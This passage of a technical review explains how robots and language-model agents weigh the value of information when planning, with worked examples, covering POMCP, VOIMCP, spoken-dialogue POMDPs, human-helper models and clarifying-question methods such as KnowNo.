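A single bell curve, or Gaussian, also cannot represent the belief of a robot that could be in either of two similar corridors. In a follow-up paper, *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping*, Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues (2011) warn that Gaussian beliefs can lead to large errors.

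### Whether to reward information directly

A penalty on variance makes the reward depend on what the robot believes as well as on what happens in the world. The ρ-POMDP, which Araya-López and colleagues introduced in 2010, generalizes this idea by making the reward a function of the belief, such as its negative entropy. In 2015, Spaan and colleagues described an alternative in which the robot can also guess the hidden fact, receiving a reward if it is right and a penalty if it is wrong. The penalty gives the robot a reason to become fairly sure before it guesses. Since the reward for guessing depends on the true state and the guess, standard POMDP methods still apply.

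The best argument for such rewards is that the goal of some tasks is to learn something. In *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, Barenboim and Indelman (2022) describe a robot whose only task is to work out where it is. No destination counts as success, so an ordinary reward can't measure it. In *MEXGEN*, Chesser, Sathyan and Ranasinghe (2024) use information gain as a reward for a similar task, in which a small drone locates radio beacons from their signal strength.

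The case for rewarding information gain is weaker when the robot also has a task to accomplish. Wei points out that the best policy for the task reward already strikes the right balance between gathering information and using it. A bonus for information gain is a concave function of the belief, higher in the middle because an uncertain robot has more to learn. Adding it to the task reward can remove the convexity that makes certainty valuable. Wei finds it less risky to use the negative of the remaining entropy as the bonus, because that quantity is convex and highest when the robot is certain.

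The harm from an information bonus depends on how much there is to learn. Suppose the robot in the tiger problem earns an extra 2 for every bit of information. As long as the tiger stays put, there is only one bit to learn, so the bonus adds at most 2 in total. Now suppose the robot can also look through a window at a traffic light that is red or green at random at each step. Each look has a reward of −1 but yields one bit, for a net gain of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, looking out of the window forever is worth 20, while the most the robot can earn from a door is 10 plus a bonus of at most 2, so it never opens a door. A designer can prevent this by counting only information about the tiger, but must then know in advance which facts matter.

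In an older compromise, which Wei traces to a 1996 paper by Cassandra and colleagues, the robot pursues its task when the entropy of its belief is low and tries to reduce the entropy when it is high. This rule is another form of confidence threshold, and it ignores the stakes for the same reason.

Rewards that depend on beliefs also take more work to compute. Many planners represent a belief as a set of sampled states, and Barenboim and Indelman report that the usual estimates of entropy take time proportional to the square of the number of samples. Some fast planners cannot use such rewards because they require a reward that is linear in the belief. Barenboim and Indelman reduce the computation by grouping K observations together and calculating the entropy once per group. They prove that this overstates the expected entropy by at most log K, and they split the groups further until the planner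 is certain to choose the same action as it would without grouping.

Chesser and colleagues try to save time by changing how the drone predicts its readings. A common method averages the object's possible positions and calculates the reading that the average position would produce. If a beacon is either 100 metres to the left of the sensor or 100 metres to the right, the average position is at the sensor, so the predicted distance is zero. Their method samples possible positions, calculates the reading for each, and averages the readings, which gives the correct 100 metres. In field trials, this shortened missions by up to 40%. An alternative that updated the belief separately for each of eight sampled readings took 7.6 times as long to plan and still did worse. But averaging readings can also mislead. If the beacon is either 50 or 150 metres away, the average reading is 100 metres, which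 neither position would produce.

### Sampling futures, and missing the useful ones

In theory, then, a robot rewarded only for its task should not need a bonus for information. The theory assumes the robot can solve the Bellman equation, which is impractical for all but small problems. With 5 actions and 10 possible observations, there are more than 300 million histories five steps ahead. One common shortcut assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, and Wei notes that planners using it never take an action just to gather information.

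Online planners reduce the work by choosing an action only for the current belief, carrying it out, and planning again from the new belief. Silver and Veness published the best known of them, POMCP, in 2010. It draws a possible state from the belief, simulates a series of actions and observations from there, records the total reward, and repeats this as often as time allows. The results form a tree that branches at every action and every observation. At each belief in the tree, POMCP tries the action with the highest score:

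Q(b, a) + c √(log N(b) / N(b, a))

Q(b, a) is the average reward so far from taking action a at belief b, N(b) is the number of visits to b, and N(b, a) is the number of times the planner has tried a there. The second term steers some simulations towards actions the planner has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly it does so.

Pokharel explains why this method can overlook useful sensing. A simulation in which the robot stops to gather information scores lower than one in which it heads for the goal, unless the robot also makes the right moves afterwards and collects the reward. This rarely happens in early simulations, so the score for sensing stays low and the planner uses its remaining simulations on other actions. The tiger problem does not expose this weakness because the reward comes so soon after the first sound.

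Pokharel designed the Long Hallway to demonstrate this. The robot is in one of two hallways that are identical except that the goal and trap are swapped. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, entering the trap brings a penalty of 100, and every other move brings a penalty of 1. A short side corridor leads to a spot where the robot can tell which hallway it is in, but the goal is at least eight moves from that spot. With five actions, there are about 390,000 sequences of eight moves, and very few of them reach the goal.

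POMCP never entered the side corridor in 100 runs. Pokharel then added a bonus to each action's score, based on the largest reduction in entropy found anywhere below that action in the search tree. The table compares the two planners' average rewards, after tuning both, in the hallway described above and in a longer one.

| Hallway | Measure | POMCP | With entropy bonus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
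| Shorter | Total reward | 4.9 | 82.4 | 88 |
| Shorter | Discounted reward | 2.0 | 28.4 | 44.8 |
| Longer | Total reward | 12.6 | 52.7 | 86 |
| Longer | Discounted reward | 5.5 | −0.1 | 38.5 |

The bonus fixed the original failure, but the robot sometimes wasted time by waiting or by making a move and undoing it. In the longer hallway, these delays reduced its discounted reward below what POMCP earned by guessing.

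Unlike a reward for information, this bonus only affects which futures the planner simulates, and it shrinks as simulations accumulate, though very slowly. With Pokharel's weight of 500 and natural logarithms, settling a 50/50 question still adds about 93 to an action's score after a million tries, almost as much as reaching the goal. This may partly explain the dawdling. The experiment also used only one environment, which was designed to expose POMCP's weakness and in which the robot was uncertain only about what it needed to know.

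### Ignoring observations that would not change the plan

Laouar and colleagues instead use the value of information to find the points in a plan where the robot can ignore its observations. Observations that would not change the plan keep the belief on a linear part of the value function, so a planner that branches on them wastes simulations.

The planner VOIMCP gives every action a closed-loop and an open-loop version. After a closed-loop action, the plan branches on each possible observation. After an open-loop action, it continues along a single branch as if the robot had seen nothing. VOIMCP reduces the estimated value of each closed-loop action by a small percentage, κ, so it tends to branch only when the observation appears to improve the result by more than that. With 4 actions and 10 observations, three closed-loop steps produce 64,000 histories and three open-loop steps produce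 64. The robot still uses its real sensors and replans after each step.

Laouar and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three simulated tasks: tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging an opponent in a grid with about 1.5 million possible observations. They allowed 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision. VOIMCP had the highest average reward on all three tasks and searched further ahead than POMCP's ordinary tree search. It did best with κ between 1% and 3%, but still beat the other planners with κ as high as 20%.

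The mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. With κ at 1% and a discount factor of 0.95, it allows a loss of up to a fifth of the largest possible return.

In the same experiments, a planner that favours actions with high observation entropy did worst of all the planners compared. On two of the tasks, it lost even to a planner that ignored all future observations. Laouar and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus may have drawn the search towards observations irrelevant to the reward. That is compatible with the success of an entropy bonus in the shorter hallway, where only the goal's location was uncertain. The two bonuses use different formulas, so the comparison is not exact.

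VOIMCP may not solve the problem in the Long Hallway. Laouar and colleagues acknowledge that their planner may keep choosing open-loop actions if its search fails to detect that an observation is very valuable. This failure seems likely when a clue becomes useful only after a long and exact series of moves, a case they did not test.

### Learning what a map is worth

Another approach is to estimate the value of information during training, when the correct answer is available. Arnob and Stein (2024) do this in *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty by Learning the Value of Information*. Their simulated robot has to reach a goal in a partly mapped building. It chooses between frontiers, the boundaries of the space it has seen. For each frontier, a neural network predicts the chance that the goal can be reached that way, the travel distance if it can, and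 the distance wasted if it can't.

The basic version of the planner picks the frontier with the lowest expected travel distance. It treats a dead end purely as a loss, even if the dead end contains a map of the building. Arnob and Stein correct this by subtracting the distance that the information is likely to save later. To produce training examples, they run the basic planner in buildings whose full layout they know. At each step, they compare the robot's progress with the progress it would have made if the region beyond a frontier had already been visible. They add up these differences over the rest of the trip to get the value of revealing that region. Since this value is a distance, nobody has to choose a weight for converting bits of information into metres.

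They tested the planner in three kinds of simulated building. In the J-Intersection and the much larger Ring Office, an area off the robot's route shows which colour of hallway leads to the goal. In the Parallel Hallway, one room contains a complete map, without which the robot has to try door after door to find a way through. The table shows the average distance travelled over 100 trials in each of the first two environments and 250 test maps in the third. The optimistic planner assumes all unseen space is open.

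| Environment | Optimistic planner | Basic learned planner | With learned value of information | Always finds the map first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Intersection | 133.6 | 107.8 | 93.8 | – |
| Ring Office | 542.6 | 310.6 | 196.7 | – |
| Parallel Hallway | 252.4 | 254.0 | 228.1 | 258.0 |

The Parallel Hallway is the most informative test, because the map is not always worth fetching. A robot that always went for the map travelled slightly further on average than one that never deliberately looked for it. The robot that estimated the map's value travelled about 10% less than either planner without that estimate. In one trial that started close to the goal, it set off towards the map room, then turned back and looked for the goal directly.

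The first two environments were built to make the detour worthwhile, and all three test sets came from the same generators as the training buildings. A robot in an unfamiliar kind of building would have less reason to trust its estimates. The method also values each region separately. If two rooms contained the same map, the planner's formula could count the full saving from both, even though the robot would learn nothing new from the second map.

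## Robots that treated people as a source of observations

A robot can ask a person for information instead of driving into the light or looking for a map. In a POMDP the reply is one more observation, and the planner calculates its value as it would for a sound from behind a door. But people are less dependable than sensors. They may be out, busy or mistaken, and they may get tired of being asked. To treat a person as a sensor, someone has to decide how often the person will answer, how often the answer will be right, and how much reward to subtract for the interruption. Designers have often simply chosen these numbers.

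### A robot that was unsure what it had heard

Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, planned conversations for Flo, a prototype robot assistant for elderly people. The hidden state was what the user wanted. The model had 13 states and 20 actions, ten that did something for the user and ten that asked clarifying questions. The speech recognizer returned one of 16 keywords or a signal that it had recognized nothing. The reward was 100 for a correct response and −1 for a clarifying question.

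A planner based on an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) needs the current state as input, so it treats the speech recognizer's output as correct. In a companion paper, *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots* (2000), Roy and colleagues compared MDP and POMDP dialogue managers under the same noisy conditions. They report that the POMDP manager made fewer mistakes and automatically adjusted its policy as speech recognition got worse.

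A smaller version of the model shows why a robot would ask a confirmation question. Suppose that, at the start, a user is equally likely to want to know what is on NBC, what is on ABC, or what time it is. A wrong response has a reward of −100. The recognizer returns the keyword "NBC" 60% of the time if the user wants NBC, 20% if they want ABC, which sounds similar, and 5% if they want the time. If the robot asks "NBC?", it hears the correct yes or no 95% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but the rewards for a correct response and a question are Flo's.

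| What the robot has heard | Wants NBC | Wants ABC | Wants the time | Value of acting on the likeliest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | −33 |
| "NBC" | 71% | 24% | 6% | 41 |
| "NBC", then "yes" | 98% | 2% | under 1% | 96 |
| "NBC", then "no" | 11% | 71% | 18% | 42 |

After hearing "NBC", the robot can read out the NBC listings for an expected reward of 41. If it asks for confirmation first, it will hear "yes" with probability 0.685 and "no" with probability 0.315, so asking has an expected reward of 0.685 × 96 + 0.315 × 42 − 1, or about 78. The robot therefore asks, even though nobody has written a rule that says when to confirm. A manager that accepted the keyword as heard would have answered immediately and been wrong 29% of the time.

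The robot asks more questions if the recognizer gets worse, because the keyword then shifts its belief less, and it stops asking if the recognizer gets much better. No plan that includes a question can be worth more than 99, so once the robot is over 99.5% sure, it should always answer straight away.

By the same calculation, a planner that follows these rewards will ask someone who has just said "yes" to say it again, which most people would find strange. After the first "yes", the robot is 98% sure, and answering has an expected reward of 96. Asking "NBC?" a second time raises the expected reward to at least 97, because answering immediately carries a 2% risk of losing 100 and a question subtracts only 1. With a penalty of 5 per question, the robot would still ask the first time but not the second.

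Flo's designers set a penalty of 100 for asking the user to repeat themselves and a penalty of 1 for asking a clarifying question. It is hard to believe that "Sorry, could you say that again?" bothers people a hundred times as much as "Did you mean NBC?" Even with this penalty, asking for a repeat could still be better than guessing. If all ten of the robot's services were equally likely, a guess would have an expected reward of −80, so asking for a repeat would be better as long as the next decision was worth more than 20.

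### Larger conversations

Williams and Young's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems* (2007) divided the hidden state into three parts: the user's goal, what the user has just said, and the history of the conversation. This separates two sources of error that Flo's keywords combined. One probability describes how often the recognizer mishears a sentence, and another describes what a user with a given goal would say in reply to a given question. An engineer can estimate the first from recordings, but the second depends on how people behave and changes with the question.

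The state space grows quickly. A travel system that needs two cities out of a thousand and a day of the week has about seven million possible goals. In *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, Williams (2010) recounts that early work on "toy" systems confirmed the benefits of POMDPs, but researchers ran into trouble when they applied them directly to realistic problems. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) describe exact representation and planning as intractable.

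Williams and Young dealt with this by planning in a much smaller summary model, in which the user wants either the most likely goal or something else. The system keeps its full belief but uses this summary to choose the type of action, such as confirming or asking an open question. The summary loses information about the other goals. If the system is 60% sure of Leeds, the other 40% may all be on Luton or may be spread over a hundred towns. "Leeds or Luton?" is a good question only in the first case, but a summary that records only the 60% is the same in both.

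### Asking about preferences

In a dialogue POMDP like Flo's, the user knows what they want and the system has to find out which item on a list it is. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) addresses a harder case, in which the system has to recommend something and the hidden state is the user's utility function, a set of numbers representing how much they value each outcome. Each question takes the user's time and effort, and some parts of the utility function hardly affect the final recommendation, so Boutilier treats choosing what to ask as a sequential decision problem.

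In a standard question in this field, the system asks the user to choose between a given outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, a user who prefers the sure outcome must value it at more than p. The system can choose any p, so it can ask infinitely many questions.

Suppose the system has to recommend either a hotel that the user is known to value at 0.8 or a new one whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It can first ask whether the user values the new hotel at more than p. With p = 0.5, the answer yields a full bit of information but cannot change the recommendation, because even after a yes, the new hotel's average value is only 0.75. With p = 0.8, the answer yields only 0.72 bits, but one time in five it reveals that the new hotel is better, by 0.1 on average,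 so the question is worth 0.02. No single question of this type is worth more here, so if the effort of answering outweighs 0.02, the system should recommend the familiar hotel without asking.

Standard POMDP methods could not solve this problem because both the states and the questions are continuous. Boutilier's main contribution is a computational method that represents the belief with a few parameters, approximates the value function, and improves the question by adjusting p in small steps. To use the model, someone must still express the user's effort in the same units as the quality of a recommendation.

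### Buying a perfect answer

*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) reduces the robot's sources of information to one, an oracle. The robot gets no observations from the world, but at any time it can ask the oracle to reveal the hidden state, which is the robot's exact situation. Each request carries a fixed penalty. The oracle may be a person or a very accurate sensor.

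This makes planning easier, because the robot learns nothing between consultations and can predict exactly how its belief will develop. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on one move in ten, turning in the wrong place subtracts 20 points from its reward, and asking the oracle subtracts 3. If the robot has moved once since it last asked and is about to turn, it has a 10% chance of being in the wrong place. The expected loss is 2 points, less than the 3 for asking, so it should turn. After two moves, the chance is 19% and the expected loss is 3.8 points, so it should ask first.

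Armstrong-Crews and Veloso report solving a problem with hundreds of thousands of "action-states" and far outperforming an earlier approximate method on it. Their first algorithm used the solution to the ordinary Markov decision process and compared the value of consulting the oracle with that of acting. It was fast but rarely found the best policy. Their follow-up, *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008), added lookahead.

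The model leaves out the robot's own sensors, which can greatly change how much a person's help is worth. Suppose the robot in the tiger problem can also walk away for a reward of zero. Without a microphone, it should walk away unless it gets help. Someone who knows where the tiger is could let it earn 10 instead, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is below 10. With the microphone, the robot can expect about 5.2 by listening, so it should accept a penalty of no more than about 4.8 for the same answer.

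### Helpers who are out, or wrong

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes a robot that relies on the people in an office building, who are not always available or accurate, instead of on a supervisor whose job is to help it. In the paper's model, the HOP-POMDP (for "human observation provider"), the hidden state is the robot's own state, such as where it is in the building. The robot can ask a person about this state, and the model gives the probability of getting an answer and the probability that the answer is right. Asking carries a penalty, as it does with an oracle, but the person may not answer.

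Absence and error reduce the value of a question in different ways. In the earlier branch example, with a loss of 9 for a wrong deletion, an answer that was right 90% of the time was worth 0.36. If the user is at their desk only 40% of the time, the question is worth 40% of that, or 0.14. If the user is always there but right only 80% of the time, the question is worth just 0.02, because the answer barely justifies deleting anything. When a mistake does a lot of harm, it can be better to ask an accurate person who is usually out than a slightly less accurate one who is always there.

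Silence can be informative too. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be outside either of two offices, one occupied 90% of the time and the other 20%. If it asks where it is, it would get no answer 10% of the time at the first office and 80% of the time at the second, so silence should make it 89% sure that it is outside the second.

Rosenthal and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns people's availability and accuracy while the robot works, rather than relying on guesses. Availability is easy to count, but accuracy is harder to measure because the robot doesn't know the answers to its own questions. Instead, it can compare what people say with its other evidence. If its sensors strongly indicate that it is outside the laboratory and a passer-by says it is outside the kitchen, the disagreement counts mostly against the passer-by's accuracy. They report that the algorithm's estimates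 came close to the true values without an oracle to check the answers. However, the comparison requires reasonably independent evidence. If the robot's belief comes mainly from what the same person told it a minute ago, it will mistake that person's consistent errors for accuracy.

The work belongs to a larger project at Carnegie Mellon University, in which robots called CoBots carried out errands and escorted visitors around office buildings. The CoBots had no arms, so they had to ask passers-by to press lift buttons. These requests differ from the questions above because the person provides a physical action. The robot may have exact information about its location and the button it needs, but not about whether anyone will come along to press it.

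Rosenthal and Veloso's *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Humans* (2012) considers what the robot should do when nobody is there to help. It can wait by the lift or go to an office and ask someone to come. Going to an office may be quicker but interrupts someone's work. How long the robot should wait depends on what it knows about how often people pass. If people pass at random at a known average rate, the expected remaining wait is the same after ten minutes as at the start, so the robot should either leave at once or stay until someone comes. If the robot doesn't know the rate, ten minutes without a passer-by suggests that the building is nearly empty, so waiting for a while and then going to an office makes sense.

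### Choosing a question about a command

A robot told to "put the pallet on the truck" has to work out which pallet and which truck. Tellex, Thaker and colleagues (2012), in *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, had a robot ask targeted questions about such commands and combine the answers with the original words. Deits, Tellex and colleagues extended the method in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2013). The hidden state is the mapping from phrases to objects. The robot can ask about a particular phrase, and it chooses the question expected to reduce the entropy of the mapping most.

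If two pallets fit the description equally well, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about "the pallet". If it is 95% sure which truck the speaker means, it has 0.29 bits about "the truck", so it asks about the pallet. Deits and colleagues found that their robot understood commands more accurately than in earlier work and needed fewer questions than when it chose them by simpler methods.

The method assigns no penalty to asking a question. The robot asks its questions immediately after the command, without weighing whether to ask or get on with the job. It would ask which of two pallets to move even if both held identical bricks.

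In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (2017), Whitney, Rosen and colleagues had a robot decide whether to ask a question. Several objects were within its reach, and the hidden state was which one the person wanted, which the robot inferred from speech and gestures. According to Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), the robot handed over the object when it was certain enough. Otherwise, it held its gripper over its best guess and asked, "this one?" The main drawback of asking was the delay, and Eric Rosen, a co-lead author, said that a robot that is already certain should not ask, because the question "just takes up time".

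The gripper's position is part of the question, since a "yes" refers to whichever object is under it. Whitney and colleagues also assume that the person is cooperating, so the robot can infer more from each reply. If there are two markers on the table and the person says no to the first, the robot can hand over the second without asking again.

Whitney and colleagues tested the system with 16 participants. Digital Trends reported that it was 25% faster and 2.1% more accurate than a state-of-the-art baseline. The time saved was a little over two seconds per request. The accuracy gain is small for a study of this size, and the speed is the better argument for the method. Whitney and colleagues note that earlier systems either asked nothing or followed a fixed policy for asking. Some of the time saved probably came from skipping questions that a fixed policy would have asked.

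### When the robot may have the wrong model of the user

All of these robots rely on probabilities for what people will say when they want something, and a designer may have little basis for choosing them. In *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, Doshi and Roy (2008) model a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken commands, using the earlier idea of treating such unknowns as hidden state. The hidden state includes both where the user wants to go and how this particular user talks.

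The robot can ask an ordinary clarifying question, such as "Do you want to go to the kitchen?", or ask whether its planned action is right. The second kind of question can also reveal that its model is wrong. Doshi and Roy tested the approach in simulation and on the wheelchair, which could learn new words and a user's preferred expressions without a long training period of constant questions.

An answer of this kind can remain useful after the current task. Suppose a user says "the parlour", and the wheelchair assigns equal probability to the living room and the dining room. A planner that starts afresh with each request has to ask every time, while one that keeps its belief about the user's vocabulary can ask once. If a wrong trip has a penalty of 10 and a question has a penalty of 8, the question is worth asking for two trips but not for one, because guessing has an expected penalty of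 5 for one trip and 10 for two if the wheelchair learns nothing from the first.

A robot can even ask about something unrelated to the current task. In Yedidsion's *Robots that Learn to Communicate through Natural Human Dialog*, a person asks for the green bottle, and the robot may ask whether a certain object is red. The answer doesn't help with this request but may help the robot understand the next person's. With a learned policy for when to ask such questions, the robot identified objects more accurately and in shorter conversations than with a fixed policy.

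### Whether the numbers describe real people

The planners find policies that work well for the people in their models. How well those policies suit real people depends on the assumed penalty for a question and the assumed accuracy of an answer, which need not all be equally precise. In the NBC example, the first confirmation improves the expected reward by about 38 before the penalty is subtracted. The designer set the penalty at 1, so the true penalty could be 37 times as high and the robot would still be right to ask. The second confirmation becomes a mistake if the true penalty is more than about 3. A rough estimate of the penalty is therefore enough for deciding whether to ask when the robot is quite unsure, but it is not enough for deciding when to stop.

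It is doubtful that every question has a negative reward. Yedidsion reports that an "inquisitive" robot, which asked more questions, was more accurate and that people rated it as more fun to interact with. But the participants had agreed to spend time with a robot, and its questions may have been the most entertaining part. Someone who needs a robotic wheelchair to take them to the bathroom might react differently to its questions.

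With a fixed penalty per question, the tenth question in a row also counts as no more annoying than the first. Bui, Zwiers and colleagues partly address this in *Affective Dialogue Management Using Factored POMDPs* by adding the user's emotional state to the hidden state. They tested the model on a route navigation dialogue in which the system had to find out one piece of information, and report that it improved the dialogue manager. In such a model, a question can make the user more stressed, and a stressed user may give less reliable answers. But the designer also has to specify how stress builds up and how it affects people's answers, which is harder to measure than a fixed penalty.

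Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed potential helpers about how far they would walk for a robot, when it could interrupt them and how often. They used the answers to set the costs in their planner. This is better than guessing, although people's survey answers may not match how they feel once the robot has asked for help several times in a week.

The accuracy of an answer depends on how the robot asks. In *How Robots' Questions Affect the Accuracy of the Human Responses* (2009), Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso studied what a robot should tell people along with its question, such as the context or its own best guess. When the wording affects accuracy, the robot would need several accuracy figures for each person, one for each way of asking. The value of the second confirmation in the NBC example depended on errors being independent, as did the value of the second answer about the branches.

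Many users in the object-fetching study thought that the robot understood prepositional phrases, which its model did not cover, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused*. Suppose someone asks for "the bowl next to the spoon". A model that only picks out the names of objects has equally good evidence for the bowl and the spoon, so the robot asks about one of them, and the person's reply settles the matter. To the person, this looks like a sensible question from a robot that understood nearly everything, so they have no reason to stop using phrases it can't interpret, and the robot will have the same problem next time.

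## Computing the value of a question with a language model

The designers of Flo had to list in advance everything a user might want and how likely each reply was. For almost any request, a language model can list what the user might want, predict how they would reply to a new question, and estimate how well a result would suit them. Several recent systems use a language model for all three tasks and do the arithmetic with an ordinary program.

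For the earlier request "delete the old branch", one call to the model returns `checkout-legacy` and `checkout-v1` as candidate intentions, and another gives them weights of 60% and 40%. The weighted candidates serve as the belief. In a further call, the model plays a user who means `checkout-v1` and answers the question "Do you mean the one that changed last week?" Simulated answers like this replace an observation model. A last call scores how pleased that user would be if the agent deleted `checkout-legacy`, and this score serves as the reward. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) formally connects language-model planning to POMDPs for agents that may be wrong about both the effects of their actions and what they observe.

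### A threshold with a guarantee

The simplest systems skip the simulated answers and the scoring, and ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Someone still has to choose that threshold, and a language model's confidence may not reflect how often it is right. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold from data. Their system, KnowNo, used language models that are now obsolete, but it had a guarantee on its success rate that the newer systems below lack.

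A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" sees a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds an option E for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the program reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

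A statistical method called conformal prediction then reduces the five options to a smaller set. The designers first collect scenarios for which they know the right option, and record the model's score for that option in each. Suppose they have 19 scenarios and accept a failure rate of 20%. They sort the 19 scores from high to low and use the 16th as a cutoff, say 0.30. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.80 and the metal one 0.15, only the plastic bowl is left and the robot acts. If they score 0.50 and 0.40, both stay in the set and the robot asks the person to choose.

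If the new scenario comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any of the 20 places in the ranking. That score therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of reaching the cutoff, so the set contains the right option at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards options D and E, the system still met its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

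A small set of calibration scenarios may be unrepresentative by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and made the cutoff stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. By their formula, a target of 85% means calibrating to about 89%. For multi-step tasks, they recorded the right option's lowest score across all steps, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

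The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, the person always chooses correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. In a food-sorting test on a real robot arm, with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo made the right plan 76% of the time but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, tuned to the same success rate, asked in every trial. Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the baselines.

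Like any confidence threshold, KnowNo also doesn't account for the stakes. Its permitted failure rate is an average over all scenarios, so a robot that meets an 85% success target could have most of its failures in tasks that involve metal and microwaves.

Researchers working on later threshold methods have looked for better signals of when to ask. Matsnev separated doubt about the request from doubt about the next action. *CLAIM* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions on any subject, combines the entropy of the model's answers with the model's own judgement of whether the question is ambiguous, and reports that neither is enough alone. A better signal still needs a threshold, and the best threshold can vary widely. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned an entropy threshold for Llama-3.1-70B, the best setting was 0.25 if the agent's answer was final and 0.85 if the user could correct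 it.

### Questions chosen for information gain

A threshold determines when to ask but not what to ask. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk et al., ICLR 2025) addresses the choice of question. According to *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2025), it treats clarification as an experimental design problem, in which the agent chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain.

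An agent can compute a question's expected information gain from a list of candidate intentions and a simulated answer for each. If every intention leads to one definite answer, the expected gain equals the entropy of the predicted answers, so the best yes-or-no question splits the total probability in half. For "book a flight to London", the agent might list eight equally likely bookings, four of them in the morning and one in business class. Asking whether the user wants a morning flight yields 1 bit, and asking whether they want business class yields 0.54 bits.

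This measure works well early in a long search. With 100 equally likely candidates, a question that halves the list yields 1 bit, although a guess after the answer would still almost certainly be wrong. With two candidates left, a question that halves the list also yields 1 bit, but its answer identifies the right candidate. An agent that scores questions by bits will therefore keep asking, but it needs a separate rule for when to stop. The measure also ignores the stakes, as in the branch example. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses the same measure as a training reward for agents that use software tools.

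### Weighing the answer against its cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the language model estimate the quantities in the value-of-information formula. Their agent repeats these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each candidate intention, given the conversation so far.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intention would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
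4. For each possible answer, the program adds the imaginary exchange to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities of the intentions again.
5. From these estimates and the payoffs of the possible actions, the program calculates the question's value of information and subtracts its cost.
6. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise, it acts.

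Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. Someone must still supply the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question, but unlike a threshold, these numbers have a meaning outside the program.

The experiments tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the flight task, it had seen a user's last five choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The shopping task used product requests from which the experimenters had removed details. Each question reduced the agent's reward by 0.01 or 0.05.

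The table gives results for GPT-4.1. The first two rows combine the animal and medical games, and the figures fit a formula that adds ten animal games to one diagnosis. For the fixed number of questions and the confidence threshold, the table gives the best setting Dong and colleagues tried.

| Task | Cost per question | No questions | Fixed number | Confidence threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
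| Animals and diseases | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Animals and diseases | 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Dong and colleagues claim that their method matched or exceeded the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. That count seems to include near misses, since the method falls slightly short in the first and last rows of the table. Gemini lost clearly at two higher per-question penalties that they tried on the guessing games. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored at least 0. An agent that calculates correctly should never do much worse than one that asks nothing, because it can always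 choose to ask nothing.

The largest reported advantage, 1.36 points, is also uncertain. It comes from the guessing games with Gemini at a cost of 0.05, where one of the paper's tables lists 5.01 for the method and 3.65 for the best baseline. Another table lists 4.05 and 3.79 for what appears to be the same condition, an advantage of 0.26. The results do support the more modest claim that one untuned method came close to the best of several tuned methods in most conditions, while the best tuned method changed with the cost.

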